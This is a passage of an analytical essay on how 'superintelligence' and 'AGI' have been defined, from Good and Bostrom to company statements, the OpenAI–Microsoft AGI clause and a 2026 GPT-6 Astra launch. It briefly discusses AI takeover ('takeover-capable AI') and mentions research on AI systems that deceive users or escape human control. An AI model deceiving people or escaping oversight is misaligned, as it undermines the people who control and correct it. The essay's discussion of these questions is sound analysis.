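Good concluded that this machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out the condition. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers ends the quotation just before it. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, which reproduces the opening of an essay by Chollet, does include it. Good had already predicted an explosion in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), and thought it might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race".

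The third step works for the first machine if people designed it. That machine can be no better than the best machine people can design. Since it is a better designer than they are, it can design something better than itself. The step can be repeated only if each increase in intelligence also brings greater skill at design. An explosion also requires that the improvements don't shrink too quickly.

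Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as a person. But if the improvement halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine will be more than about 21% more intelligent than a person.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument, but doubts that they would prevent an intelligence explosion. He points out that a fairly small advantage in ability over an average person let Alan Turing design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. This is weak evidence, because Turing drew on other people's work and others were also working on computers. Chalmers thinks that if an explosion doesn't happen, the most likely reason is that people or machines decided against it.

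Steady percentage growth need not be sudden either. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, which grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double.

All these objections concern how a superintelligence might arise, so Good's definition would still hold even if no intelligence explosion happened. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes self-improvement as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside scaling up existing methods, inventing new ones, and combining large numbers of AI systems.

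### Faster, more numerous or better minds

In his 2014 book, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as something that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to enhance human thinking, quotes the rest of the passage, in which he leaves open how the machine would work and whether it would be conscious. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few exceptions, unlike Good's "all".

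A mind could qualify as superintelligent in several ways, one of which is speed. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, describes a mind that "can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster". A human-level mind running 1,000 times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in 8.76 hours and could fit a 40-year career into about 15 days. The outside world would seem extremely slow to it, and a one-hour laboratory test would feel like nearly six weeks.

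Such speeds may be physically possible. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that even the fastest neurons fire about 100 times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. If the work of one signal from a neuron took 1,000 transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. The figure of 1,000 is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out the work of deciding whether each neuron should fire.

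A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any existing system across many very general domains. It is best at work that its members can divide among themselves. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, uses finding a fact online as an example of work that is hard to divide. A person who worked ten times as fast would find the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once might find it only slightly sooner than one.

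In *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo describe a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom compares this to the difference between people and other animals. A dog whose brain ran 1,000 times faster would presumably still not learn algebra. One could object that a quality superintelligence is just a very fast person, since a patient person can carry out any computer program by hand. That may be true in principle, but a person can't do a task in any useful sense if it would take them a million years.

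Each kind of mind could lead to the others, since a fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one. Bostrom therefore thinks all could eventually accomplish the same tasks, even though each is better suited to some.

### Four thresholds

The definitions don't make clear which people a machine has to beat, or by how much. The table applies four possible thresholds to a chess engine and to a million copies of an agent that matches a good expert in every field.

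| Threshold | Chess engine | A million expert-level copies |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the best person at one task | Yes | Yes, where speed or numbers help |
| Better than each expert in every field | No | Probably for work they can divide, doubtful for the rest |
| Better than all humanity working together | No | Depends on how well the copies cooperate |
| Better than humanity by a vast margin | No | Not without many more copies, more speed or better minds |

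Judged on chess alone, the engine passes every threshold, because no group of people could beat it. Overall, it fails the last three because it can't do anything else. Bostrom allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, and *AI as IA* gives Deep Blue as an example. But by that definition, a calculator is superintelligent at arithmetic. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* argues that a calculator is just a device people use, and that AI researchers mean much more by superintelligence than fast computation.

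The copies are harder to classify. Each copy is more versatile than any person, because no human is an expert in everything, and Genewein and colleagues accept that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence. But no single copy is better than a good specialist at the specialist's own work.

Adding more minds sometimes helps surprisingly little. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online and were led by four strong players. Eliezer Yudkowsky cites the game in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as evidence that people combine their thinking inefficiently. Copies of an AI might do better because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, they could share memories and even the weight adjustments each has learned.

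Genewein and colleagues set the most exact threshold. In virtually every field, their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must finish in about a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only technology that existed in 2010, because with later technology they might build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem.

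A million copies of an AI, even working at human speed, would do ten times as much work in one year as ten thousand experts do in ten years, but more work doesn't always bring better results. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the difficulty of recognising and spreading good work. Another replied that earlier scientists had already made the easiest discoveries. Copies that shared memories might avoid the difficulty of recognising and spreading good work, but they would still face the harder discoveries that remained.

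Bostrom uses several thresholds. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote a passage in which a machine first equals an individual person, then "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity", and finally reaches "strong superintelligence", which is vastly greater than that. Chalmers suggests that a superintelligence should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

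### "Overwhelming superintelligence"

In a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, people who worry about the dangers of AI disagreed about whether the word "superintelligence" was still usable. Some people had begun to use it for systems that were excellent at certain programming tasks but couldn't stay focused or apply their skill elsewhere. One participant proposed "overwhelming superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than all of humanity, arguing that anyone who wants to keep a concept precise should give it a clumsy name that nobody will use casually. A separate term would also make it easier to discuss "moderate" superintelligences, which might be harmless individually but dangerous in large numbers.

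Others wanted to keep the word "superintelligence". They pointed out that Bostrom's definition already excludes calculators and chess computers, and that existing AI doesn't meet it. One welcomed new terms for finer distinctions but saw no reason to abandon an established word every time marketers used it loosely.

Another criticism was that "overwhelming" describes more than intelligence. Whether a machine can overwhelm humanity also depends on humanity's defences, and a machine might take over without being much cleverer than people. One participant therefore suggested "takeover-capable AI" for that danger, which is a better name because it doesn't assume a particular level of intelligence.

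The defenders of the plain word "superintelligence" are right about its history, but returning to Bostrom's definition wouldn't settle whether a machine has to outperform individual experts or all of humanity to count. The dispute is only about the word, and nobody in it denied that a machine could, in principle, be far more capable than everyone combined.

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

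In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He writes that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which a person can't, but it is much worse than a person at many other things.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the argument more carefully. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by success at goals in many environments. But they see no neutral way to weight the goals and environments, so they consider any total score arbitrary. If one formula rates a system at 3.56, an equally plausible formula will give a very different result. They propose abandoning the idea of a sequence from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence.

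But one mind can be better than another on every scale even if no single scale combines them. Suppose testers score three abilities out of ten.

| | Chess | Writing | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Broad machine | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Uneven machine | 10 | 2 | 9 |

The broad machine beats the person whatever weights the testers choose, because it is ahead in every ability. The uneven machine wins by 21 to 15 if the abilities count equally, but loses by 39 to 29 if writing counts five times as much as each of the others. A machine that is behind in a few domains can still win overall. If it is 10 points ahead of people in 98 domains and 50 points behind in two, people score higher overall only if those two domains make up more than a sixth of the total weight.

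Bostrom's definition requires this kind of lead, so it doesn't need a total score. Kelly predicts that machines will exceed people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He may be right, but his prediction makes sense only if the idea of such an entity does. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that machines with uneven abilities are much more likely than a general superintelligence. That is a forecast, not a claim that the idea is incoherent.

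The objection does weaken definitions that require a vast margin or a comparison with mice, because these need a way to measure the size of a gap as well as a ranking. If people score 100 and a machine scores 10,000, the machine seems a hundred times as intelligent. On a logarithmic scale, the scores become 2 and 4, and it seems only twice as intelligent. Chalmers admits that his argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another, and restricts it to scales that fit people's intuitions.

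In a post for the think tank IEET, Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had refused during a talk to define the levels of AI in his argument. Chalmers's published paper does define them, but only by comparison with people and mice, and it doesn't supply a scale for the comparison. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's account of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues refer to Legg and Hutter's universal measure for such a scale, but its rankings depend on the choice of programming language.

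Chalmers also restates the explosion argument without assuming general intelligence. This version requires only one ability, such as programming, that lets machines create other machines with more of that ability. Other abilities would then grow to the extent that they correlate with it. Chalmers finds such a correlation more plausible for science than for happiness, and calls the strength of these correlations an open question.

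Chollet went further in his 2017 essay, which Yudkowsky quotes at length. He denied that general intelligence exists at all, arguing that an octopus's intelligence is specialised for being an octopus and a human's for being human. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorems. Yudkowsky replied with some methods for predicting coin tosses. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next toss this chance of being heads:

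(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, for example, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 5/6. The rule gradually adapts to any biased coin, while a method that always gives 73% works only for a coin with that bias. If the sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles at about one in three, but a person notices the pattern and predicts every toss after that. None of these methods can beat guessing on a fair coin. But in any world that contains patterns, Laplace's rule is more general than the fixed answer, and a person is more general than Laplace's rule. A machine could therefore be more general than people without being perfectly general.

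Kelly and Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that tries to do everything will lose to specialised ones. That may well be true when machines compete with each other, but a superintelligence only has to outperform people. It could also include specialised parts, or use a chess engine as people do.

### Limits on what thinking can achieve

For some tasks, extra intelligence doesn't help. Two competent players will always draw at noughts and crosses, and nobody can predict a fair coin more than half the time on average. In science, the main limit is often the time and equipment that experiments need. Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He points out that living cells take days, months or years to respond to an experiment, and that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. A mind running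 1,000 times faster than a person's would still have to wait 90 days for a 90-day drug trial to finish, which would feel like 246 years.

Yudkowsky accepts that such delays matter but thinks progress could still be very fast. He imagines speeding up AI researchers' brains 1,000 times while letting them run experiments only on computers, and guesses that AI might advance 50 times as fast. That would happen if about 2% of their work still took as long as before.

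Chollet argued that self-improving systems, including science, progress at a roughly constant rate because of bottlenecks. Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially because people find ways around bottlenecks. The economy is a good counterexample to Chollet's general rule, but it has typically grown by only a few per cent a year, which is too slow to make it a good model for an intelligence explosion.

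Kelly also asks why people couldn't already be at the maximum possible intelligence. Chess and Go give us reason to doubt that they are. People had studied both games for centuries before machines far surpassed them, and AlphaGo Zero far surpassed them at Go after three days of playing against itself. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached an upper limit. These arguments make it likely that machines can go beyond people, but don't show how far machines can go in biology or politics, where they can't practise by playing themselves millions of times.

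Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and might be unable to cure ageing or restore the climate. Such limits affect forecasts of what it could do and how soon. They would make superintelligence impossible only if people were already close to them in many domains, and even then the definition would be coherent.

### Intelligence and power

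Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that what matters is power over the world, not intelligence. According to Genewein and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor envision profound effects that are no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and that arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) makes a related distinction between an individual's intelligence and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technology. The paper notes that human intelligence has not changed much. But people today can do far more than their distant ancestors, so most of the difference must come from accumulated knowledge and tools. Chollet similarly pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely gain exceptional power.

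The usual reply is that people already dominate other species through broad mental ability. Bostrom (2009), in the short essay *Superintelligence*, says that humanity owes its position to its brains, not its muscles or teeth. Yudkowsky adds that the most intelligent people have much the same brains as everyone else, so their limited power is little evidence about a mind that differs from ours as much as ours does from a chimpanzee's. For example, people reached the Moon even though the cleverest chimpanzees never built rockets.

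This is good evidence that broad ability can lead to dominance, but it doesn't separate intelligence from techne. People with modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a rocket, and those who built one relied on knowledge passed down over many generations. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* cites the Spanish conquistadors to show that small advantages can be decisive. But it attributes their advantages to science, technology and planning, not to different brains, so the example supports Jebari and Lundborg at least as well.

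An AI wouldn't have to repeat that history if people gave it access to the tools they already have. How much access it got, and how quickly, would depend on laws and institutions as well as on the machine. The objection is therefore strong against forecasts that superintelligence would quickly bring control over the world, but weak against the idea of superintelligence. A machine that met Good's definition would still meet it even if its owners never connected it to anything. Bostrom's wording is less clear, because "domains of interest" could include business and politics, where success partly means gaining power.

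### No moment of crossing

Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because existing models already are. It wouldn't surpass people at everything at once. It might overtake the best mathematicians one year and the best lawyers three years later, but never become good at telling jokes. When it became a superintelligence would depend on how many exceptions "virtually all" allows.

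The philosopher Susan Schneider calls systems with this mix of strengths and weaknesses "savant" systems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report her warning that anyone who expects machines to behave just like people before surpassing them may be caught off guard. They add that one bizarre mistake, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, doesn't prove that a machine lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. By the same reasoning, a machine that outperformed experts in almost every field could still count as superintelligent if it occasionally made an absurd error.

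An idea can be coherent even if its boundary is unclear. Noon is clearly day, even though there is no exact moment when night becomes day. Similarly, a machine that could outperform ten thousand experts on almost any problem would clearly be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, even if nobody could say when it had become one. The unclear boundary is still a reason not to use the word as if it referred to an event with a specific date.

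The kind of intelligence explosion Good described might begin before anyone had reason to call a machine a superintelligence. A machine could become better than people at designing AI while it was still worse than them at many other things.

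## When are the two terms marketing language?

Companies use "AGI" and "superintelligence" to describe their research goals, but also to raise money, recruit staff and launch products. Either word can be used as a technical term or as a slogan, so it makes more sense to judge particular uses than the words themselves.

Someone who uses either term technically states what to measure, what result is good enough, what the conditions are and who judges, so that others can test the claim and could find it false. For example, a company might announce that its model did at least as well as a typical accountant on 90% of the tasks on a published list, with internet access but no human help, in the judgement of an outside firm. Others could repeat that test to check the result. They couldn't do so if the company announced only that its model is "generally smarter than humans", because that claim doesn't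 specify a test.

The two terms are marketing language when they help to sell something and no result could show that the seller was wrong. Both conditions are necessary, because a technical statement like the accounting claim can also help sales, and researchers are often vague without selling anything.

### Rating the definitions

J. E. Aguilera Briones, who works on business innovation at a Mexican university, published a more detailed test in June 2026, in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. It asks whether a definition of AGI could serve as a public standard, one that lets independent people examine a system and reach the same verdict. It rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

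- **Clear test.** A high rating requires a procedure or threshold whose result other people could reproduce. A definition that no system could fail gets a low one.
- **Breadth.** The definition must fix a wide range of subjects in advance, or require success in conditions the system was not prepared for. It gets a low rating if people can choose the tasks when they make their claim.
- **Autonomy.** The definition should state whether the system has to act on its own initiative. Either answer can earn a high rating, and only silence earns a low one.
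- **Comparison.** The definition should state precisely whom or what the system has to match.
- **Stability.** Any change to the rule should be on record and apply only to later results, so that old scores still mean something.

An unscored audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check it, and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones keeps the audit separate from the ratings because a company that profits from a definition may still have written a good one. Aguilera Briones also refuses to add up the ratings, since a total would hide the disagreements the paper is meant to expose.

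| Kind of definition | Example | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at many tasks | A composite of common claims | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic | OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels | DeepMind's grid | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychological | The ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
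| Learning efficiency | Chollet's definition and the ARC tests | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The paper separately treats a sixth position, that no single definition is possible or desirable. It rates this position low on having a clear test and doesn't rate it on the other criteria, because the position offers no threshold to rate. The paper doesn't rate Legg and Hutter's mathematical measure.

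No definition gets a high rating for stability. ARC Prize, for instance, changed its puzzles openly and explained why, but the second version was so much harder that its scores can't be compared with those on the first. Some of the high ratings look generous. For example, the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues describe have no fixed set of questions, which seems closer to "partial" under the paper's rule. The paper defends the high rating by citing a century of experience with testing people, but concedes that this doesn't show the tests measure the same thing in machines.

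One person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and gave the ratings. As the paper acknowledges, nobody has checked whether other people would rate the definitions the same way, so the ratings are best read as one researcher's reasoned opinions. The criteria are more useful because anyone can apply them.

The paper then applies them to a common argument, that existing systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Suppose a machine beats such an adult at 15 tasks out of 20, and a company lists only those 15. The company could defend its claim under a definition based on many tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare machines with a well-educated adult, but across all ten abilities, so a machine that can't form new memories doesn't qualify. The argument sounds strong because "AGI" is associated with a demanding standard, even though the test applied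 here is easier.

Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones finds that only the definition based on many tasks could support the argument. The economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing workers, and the other three did not support the argument. The finding for learning efficiency is out of date because it relies on a score of 24% on ARC's second version, and machines have since scored far higher.

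Someone who believes AGI has arrived could reply that the strict definitions are wrong, because a machine that already does most of what an educated adult is paid to do shouldn't also have to solve odd puzzles to qualify. The paper accepts this as a legitimate argument about which definition to use. But people should make that argument openly and state what they stand to gain, instead of presenting their verdict as a discovery about the machine.

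### What the companies' own terms specify

Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy used the term in the name of the company they founded in June 2024, Safe Superintelligence Inc. In their launch statement, they called superintelligence "within reach" and promised "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. They described their business plan in some detail, saying the company would improve its systems' abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and would not let product cycles distract it. But they did not define "superintelligence" or "safe", or give a date after which the claim that superintelligence was "within reach" would be proved wrong.

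Sutskever later added some detail by describing a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that learns each job quickly. Such a brilliant beginner is very different from a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and the launch statement could have meant either. Investors reportedly valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025, before it had released anything they could measure against either description.

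Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter about "personal superintelligence" in July 2025. He wrote that the company had seen glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He described a future in which everyone would have an assistant that knew them well and helped them pursue their own goals, probably through devices such as smart glasses. He contrasted this with the approach of companies that wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work.

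This description doesn't specify how able the assistant has to be. "Personal" refers to who gets a system, and a helpful assistant of quite ordinary ability could fit the rest. OpenAI has since announced a similar product under the other name. *OpenAI outlines vision for a personal AI assistant for everyone* describes a planned "personal AGI" that would help people with everyday tasks, work, learning and discovery. Researchers use "AGI" and "superintelligence" for very different levels of ability, but the two companies use them for much the same kind of assistant.

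Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, introduced the term "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He meant very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within limits and tends to address particular problems, in contrast to a highly autonomous system with unlimited scope. "Humanist" is therefore a promise about purpose and control, which could be important but doesn't help anyone decide whether a system is superintelligent.

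Suleyman's most testable example was a Microsoft medical system that had solved about 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. That is a technical claim, with a measure and a comparison, so critics could examine how the test was run. They pointed out that the doctors in the study had to work without the colleagues, textbooks and internet searches they would normally rely on for a difficult case. The system is also narrow, so it is a "medical superintelligence" only in the sense that a chess engine is superintelligent at chess.

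Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids both terms. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he objected that "AGI" was imprecise and had gathered too much science-fiction baggage and hype, and wrote about "powerful AI" instead. He listed its properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
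- It can use everything available to a person who works remotely, such as text, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
- It can work by itself for hours, days or weeks, and asks questions when it needs to.
- It has no body, but can control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer.
- Its owners can run millions of copies at once, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

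Amodei's description comes closest of the four to a technical use. It states conditions that the others leave out, such as tools, working time and the number of copies, and parts of it are clear enough to test. For example, a model that lost track of its work after an hour would not qualify. But he didn't say how to compare a machine with a Nobel Prize winner, how many fields count as "most", or who would decide.

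He chose a modest name for an ambitious claim. Millions of fast copies, each better than leading scientists in most fields, would come close to what Bostrom calls superintelligence and would far exceed most definitions of AGI. Ranking the companies' ambitions by how grand their words sound would put Anthropic last, although it describes a more capable machine than Meta does.

### The contract that depended on AGI

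For almost seven years, a clause in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft gave the word "AGI" financial consequences. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced the clause through the companies' public statements. In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

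Deciding when that had happened was difficult because OpenAI's published definition, in its Charter, was loosely worded. According to public accounts that Aguilera Briones cites, OpenAI would also have made the initial decision itself. It would therefore have been applying its own definition when the result could free its technology from a partner's claims.

The companies later seem to have agreed on a more exact definition. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to TechCrunch's summary of the report, which Willison quotes, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion.

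This version has a measure and a threshold, so it is closer to a technical use than the Charter's definition. But it required only the ability to generate the profits, so the companies could have disagreed over a forecast long before the money arrived. The threshold makes sense as a rule for repaying investors, because Microsoft would keep its rights until the technology could generate the money Microsoft was owed. It makes little sense as a definition of general intelligence, because a limited but popular chatbot might earn $100 billion.

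In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until the panel did so. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The public announcement did not explain what the panel would measure. An independent panel is better than a judge with a stake in the outcome, but without an agreed measure, the experts could have disagreed about AGI just as researchers do. In February 2026 the companies said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed.

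Two months later they removed the condition. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The announcement never mentions AGI. It says OpenAI will continue to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman confirmed in September that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract.

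The companies have not explained why they dropped the condition, so the change doesn't prove that they found AGI impossible to define. But when they wanted predictability, they chose calendar dates and a cap on payments, which don't require a theory of intelligence. They had already tried the word "AGI", reportedly a profit figure, and a panel of experts. Aguilera Briones adds that OpenAI and Microsoft could at least renegotiate. A government that wrote a company's definition of AGI into its own rules would have no say when the company changed it.

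### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been distancing himself from the term AGI for more than a year by the time the company launched GPT-6 Astra. In the summer of 2025 he called it "not a super-useful term", according to Fortune (2025), which described a wider retreat from the word. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted in April 2025 that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but a few months later he urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. The AI researcher Andrew Ng and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, both called AGI "overhyped".

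Altman later told the Big Technology Podcast that people had gone wrong with AGI because "we never defined that", Windows Central reported. This was odd, since OpenAI's Charter had contained a definition since 2018 and its contract with Microsoft contained another. He suggested treating AGI as having already gone "whooshing by" and defining superintelligence properly instead. His proposed definition was a system that could outperform any person, even one using AI, as president of the United States, head of a major company or director of a very large scientific laboratory.

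That proposal is better than most company language because it names the jobs and the people AI must outperform. It also lets those people use AI, a useful condition that few other definitions include. But a country can't repeat the same presidency to compare a person with a machine, and voters would disagree about which had done better.

Altman went further on the podcast *Sources*, calling AGI "a very poorly defined" term and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. Sources' *Trailer* dates the episode to 1 September 2026. Two days later, OpenAI launched Astra and Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

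Brockman hedged his claim more than that sentence suggests. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thought it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to a report by The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that it was no longer tied to a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He said he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but that it had arrived in bits and pieces (Fortune, 2026). He also singled out Astra's ability to operate a computer, such as to fill in forms and work through spreadsheets.

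*OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports Brockman's plainest statement, "I think we're there." In the same briefing, he left it "up to the reader" to decide whether Astra qualified. That left each reader to judge without a measure or threshold, and no result could show that a feeling was unreasonable. Brockman may well have been sincere, and some definitions may support him, but by the test above, the launch statement was marketing language.

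Siegler, a technology columnist, reached the same conclusion and found the statement flippant. He argued that OpenAI had itself loaded the term with meaning, partly through the contract, and that announcing AGI alongside a product would suggest the world was about to change overnight. Altman was no more consistent, and apparently still found the term useful in marketing. At a preview of Astra for important customers, he predicted that it would be the first model to invent new things that mattered and called that "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios (2026).

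At the launch, OpenAI also made claims that users could check. It told reporters that Astra could lay out a printed circuit board in a specific design program and draft a tax return from a wage statement, as Axios reported. The company had classified Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its preparedness framework, the rules it uses to manage dangerous abilities. A model at that level may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests and restricted the most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

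The boundaries of "Critical" are also vague, and OpenAI both defines the term and decides when it applies. Aguilera Briones notes that the company's leaders make the final decision under the framework, on the advice of an internal safety group. Anthropic also judges its own models under its scaling policy, though it publishes a record of changes and aims for outside review. Still, the cybersecurity label described a particular ability and changed what OpenAI did with the model, whereas by September the AGI label no longer had any effect, even in the company's contract with its largest partner.

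Critics of the launch were not always more exact. Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. His prediction makes a clear comparison, but it tests whether Astra matches people at everything, which Brockman had not claimed. Rebecca Johnson was more careful. She did not believe that Astra was AGI, because no definition or measure was stable enough to support that verdict. The same reasoning would also prevent anyone from establishing that Astra was not AGI.

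### Should researchers give up the goal?

In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that even "AI" is a marketing term, because it lumps together unrelated technologies and makes them sound like one increasingly intelligent thing. In their view, predictions that AGI will save humanity and warnings that it will destroy humanity both exaggerate the technology's abilities and draw attention away from the harm it is already doing to workers and to people subject to automated decisions. They also object to the idea of a single general intelligence, which they connect with the history of IQ testing and eugenics.

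This criticism works well against a company that sells a translation program and a medical scheduler as steps towards the same grand goal. It is less convincing as an argument that the goal is meaningless. Someone else can accurately measure what a product does even if its seller exaggerates, and a bad history of measuring people doesn't show that machines can't differ in how many kinds of task they can do.

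In a 2025 paper, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues made a narrower argument, that researchers should stop treating AGI as the "north-star goal" of their field. They describe six traps. The shared word creates an illusion of consensus between people who want different things. The goal encourages bad science, because nobody can properly test progress towards something undefined. It makes choices about values look purely technical. Researchers may also adopt it because of money, fashion or luck rather than its merits. The promise of generality lets them postpone hard decisions about what a system is for. Finally, the goal excludes the many people outside the field who will live with the results.

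Johnson gave an example of the hidden choice of values when she told Information Age that OpenAI's Charter favours economic productivity over care, ethical judgement and social knowledge. She asked why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them and involve more people in choosing them.

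One reply is that a vague goal can still be productive. The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 was a request for money and gave no measure of "artificial intelligence", yet it helped start a productive field. That shows a field can succeed despite a vague goal, but it doesn't show that the vagueness helped. People remember the vague goals that led somewhere, and much of the progress came from researchers who worked on specific problems such as chess or speech recognition. A field can also share a broad direction while setting specific goals. Morris and colleagues at DeepMind also found the term AGI vague, and they responded by dividing it into levels.

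How much precision a definition needs depends on its use, and Aguilera Briones distinguishes several. People who only want a common vocabulary can tolerate a vague term. Forecasters need a definition they can connect to measurable trends. Those who want early warning of danger may prefer a low threshold that sometimes raises a false alarm. Contracts and regulations need a yes-or-no answer that both sides have to accept, and a vague definition does the most damage there. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest when a researcher claims progress or a company claims success, and weakest when researchers just want to say roughly what they are working towards.

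Another reply is that commercial use doesn't make a term meaningless. Shops sell dishwasher tablets called "Quantum", and physicists still understand the word as they did before. "Superintelligence" can be defended in much the same way. Good described the idea in 1965 and Bostrom defined the word in the 1990s, long before any company used it to sell an assistant, and readers can still use Bostrom's definition to rule out products such as smart glasses.

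The defence is weaker for "AGI", which has no single original definition. Aguilera Briones claims that the term spread through marketing and fundraising faster than anyone gave it testable content. That is unfair to its early users. Gubrud defined it in 1997, and Legg and Hutter published their measure in 2007, eight years before OpenAI was founded. But those definitions disagreed from the start, so companies had no agreed meaning to distort and could choose whichever definition suited them, or none.

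Researchers can study whether AI systems deceive their users or escape human control without settling any of this, because such research concerns what particular systems do. But a court applying a law that depends on either term can't leave the decision to the reader, the way Brockman did.

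## How have governments and petitions defined superintelligence?

On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that US government documents would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He said the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake and it is not fake" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*), and he hoped the rest of the world would make the same change. He also rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and promised to encourage super intelligence, "not rein it in".

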